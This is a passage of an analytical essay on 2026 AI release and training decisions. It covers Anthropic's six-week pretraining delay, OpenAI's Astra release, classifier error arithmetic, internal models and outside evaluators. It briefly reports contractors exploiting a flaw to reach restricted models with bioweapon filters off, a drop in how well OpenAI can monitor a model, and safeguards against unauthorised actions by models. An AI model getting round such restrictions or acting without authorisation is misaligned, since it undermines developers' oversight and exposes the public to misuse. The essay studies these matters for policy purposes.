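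The six-week delay applies to pretraining, the stage that produces a base model, so it concerns a model that doesn't exist yet. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes the passage in which Amodei places the delay between November and January and says that Anthropic wanted "a higher standard of alignment and security" first. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, applies the six weeks to a model's public release. But Johnson also quotes the passage on releases, in which Amodei ties the end of the release pause to the classifiers rather than to a date.

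A thief who copied the weights could use the model as freely as anyone can use GLM-5.3, so better security protects against misuse even if Anthropic never releases the model. Better alignment, meaning that the model does what its developers intend, mainly protects against unauthorised actions by the model itself.

A classifier that works as well as before can still fall below the required standard when the model becomes more capable. Suppose that a developer receives 10 million requests a day, of which 1,000 are malicious, and that its classifier blocks 99% of the malicious requests and 1% of the harmless ones. It misses ten malicious requests a day and blocks about 100,000 harmless ones, so about 99 of every 100 blocked requests come from innocent users. Ten misses a day may be tolerable if the model can only write short programs, but may not be if it can take over a company's network. The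 developer can then make the classifier stricter, which blocks even more innocent users, or delay the release until it has a better one.

Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. The company will also wait 14 days after training a leading model before using it in research to make later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, for significantly more powerful models.

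### Releasing or waiting

OpenAI and Anthropic differ less than their announcements suggest. OpenAI paused some of Astra's development before releasing it, and Anthropic had offered graded access since June. Both accept that a developer should release a dangerous model only when its safeguards are good enough. OpenAI decided in September that its safeguards were good enough, and Anthropic decided in November that its own were not. OpenAI may have had better safeguards or a lower standard, or Anthropic may have had a more dangerous model. To learn which, outsiders would need to see the same testers attack both companies' safeguards with the same time and money.

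The best argument for OpenAI's choice is that defenders need strong models now. Criminals can already download GLM-5.3, and a hospital's security team gains nothing from an unreleased model. Unlike Z.ai, OpenAI can also withdraw its model if something goes wrong. Graded access lets everyone benefit from the model's other abilities without giving everyone its ability to write exploits.

Waiting is easier to justify when a model's safeguards are weak. Releasing it can add risk even if rivals already sell similar models, because attackers can try several models and need only one model's safeguards to fail. Suppose that four companies' safeguards each stop a given attacker 90% of the time, independently of one another. The attacker gets past at least one of them 34% of the time. A fifth model with equally good safeguards raises this to 41%, even if it has no capabilities the others lack.

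At least in theory, a company that delays a release can lose much of its lead over competitors. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei's argument that six weeks is "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a company is three months ahead, six weeks is half its lead. The delay helps less against attackers, because at the AI Security Institute's estimated rate, the length of security task that leading models can handle grows by only about 23% in six weeks.

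Investors didn't seem to mind the delay. Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% after the announcement, less than two weeks after the company joined the stock market. A single day's rise can have many causes, but this one weakens the claim that companies can't afford to wait. It also means the delay alone doesn't prove that Anthropic made a costly sacrifice.

Amodei hopes that such examples will push competitors to be more careful, which he calls a "race to the top". In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate and objects that the company also races to build the most powerful models, which encourages others to do the same. The objection is fair, but it applies to Anthropic's whole strategy and is not a reason to release a model with weak classifiers.

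### Models that stay inside the company

Keeping a model internal prevents customers from misusing it, but serious risks can remain. OpenAI applies its safeguards against unauthorised action during development as well as at release, which is sensible after the Hugging Face break-in. Staff and contractors can also misuse a model, and thieves can steal it.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a few contractors exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's models and used them outside their assigned work. The route stayed open for several weeks. For about two of those weeks it gave access to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was supposed to be restricting to chosen partners. Anthropic learned of the access from an outside tip in April and contained it within 90 minutes. The contractors did not obtain the weights or customers'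 data, but the restriction was weaker than it sounded if people at a supplier could reach the model for two weeks unnoticed.

A developer's internal models may also be its most capable. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic had a model that appeared stronger than Mythos and didn't plan to release it. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* suggests that the model might be specialised for internal work, too dangerous to release, or likely to help competitors.

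A developer that withholds a model for long also gains an advantage, because only it can use the model to secure its systems and speed up its research. Anthropic's 14-day wait limits this advantage a little, but the wait covers only research that makes later models more capable. Sharing the model with outside defenders, as in Project Glasswing, reduces the advantage and gives more people a chance to notice problems.

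### What outsiders can check

A system card lets readers see which tests the developer ran and what it admits. In Astra's system card, for example, OpenAI (2026) disclosed the unflattering drop in how well it can monitor the model. The card also lists dated changes, such as a 22 September note on updated evaluations. But developers write these documents themselves. In *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Ball (2026) quotes Amodei admitting that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

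Embedded evaluators, outside experts with access similar to an employee's, could partly solve this problem. Johnson names METR, SecureBio and Accenture as Anthropic's evaluators. Anthropic said in October that its arrangement with METR allows it to require narrow redactions in METR's reports but not to veto them. OpenAI's agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, announced in November, allow it to redact confidential information and ask for delays in publication. These evaluators can look at evidence that never reaches a system card, but they don't decide whether a model is released.

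Under its policy, Anthropic promises outside review in only some cases. It must get a review of a regular risk report if the report both covers a model that can automate AI research and has had important information removed from the public version. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also ask for a review, but Mowshowitz notes that it had not done so for the August report.

Anthropic's pretraining delay is especially hard to verify because outsiders don't know the original schedule, which companies don't usually publish. Nolan reports rumours that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption, though some experts dismissed them as overblown. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. An embedded evaluator with access to earlier plans could confirm the schedule and the reason, so the delay would be a useful test of how much evaluators are allowed to see and publish.

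Amodei wants the law to require much of this. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that he proposes compulsory testing by government agencies or organisations they license. He also proposes blocking the training or release of models that reach certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Developers would then no longer be the only judges of whether their safeguards are sufficient.

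For now, the American commitments are voluntary. Companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September, and Amodei notes that it supports steps similar to embedded evaluation. On 3 December, Reuters reported that six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on 31 January 2027, so the first auditors may start work before they have a common standard.
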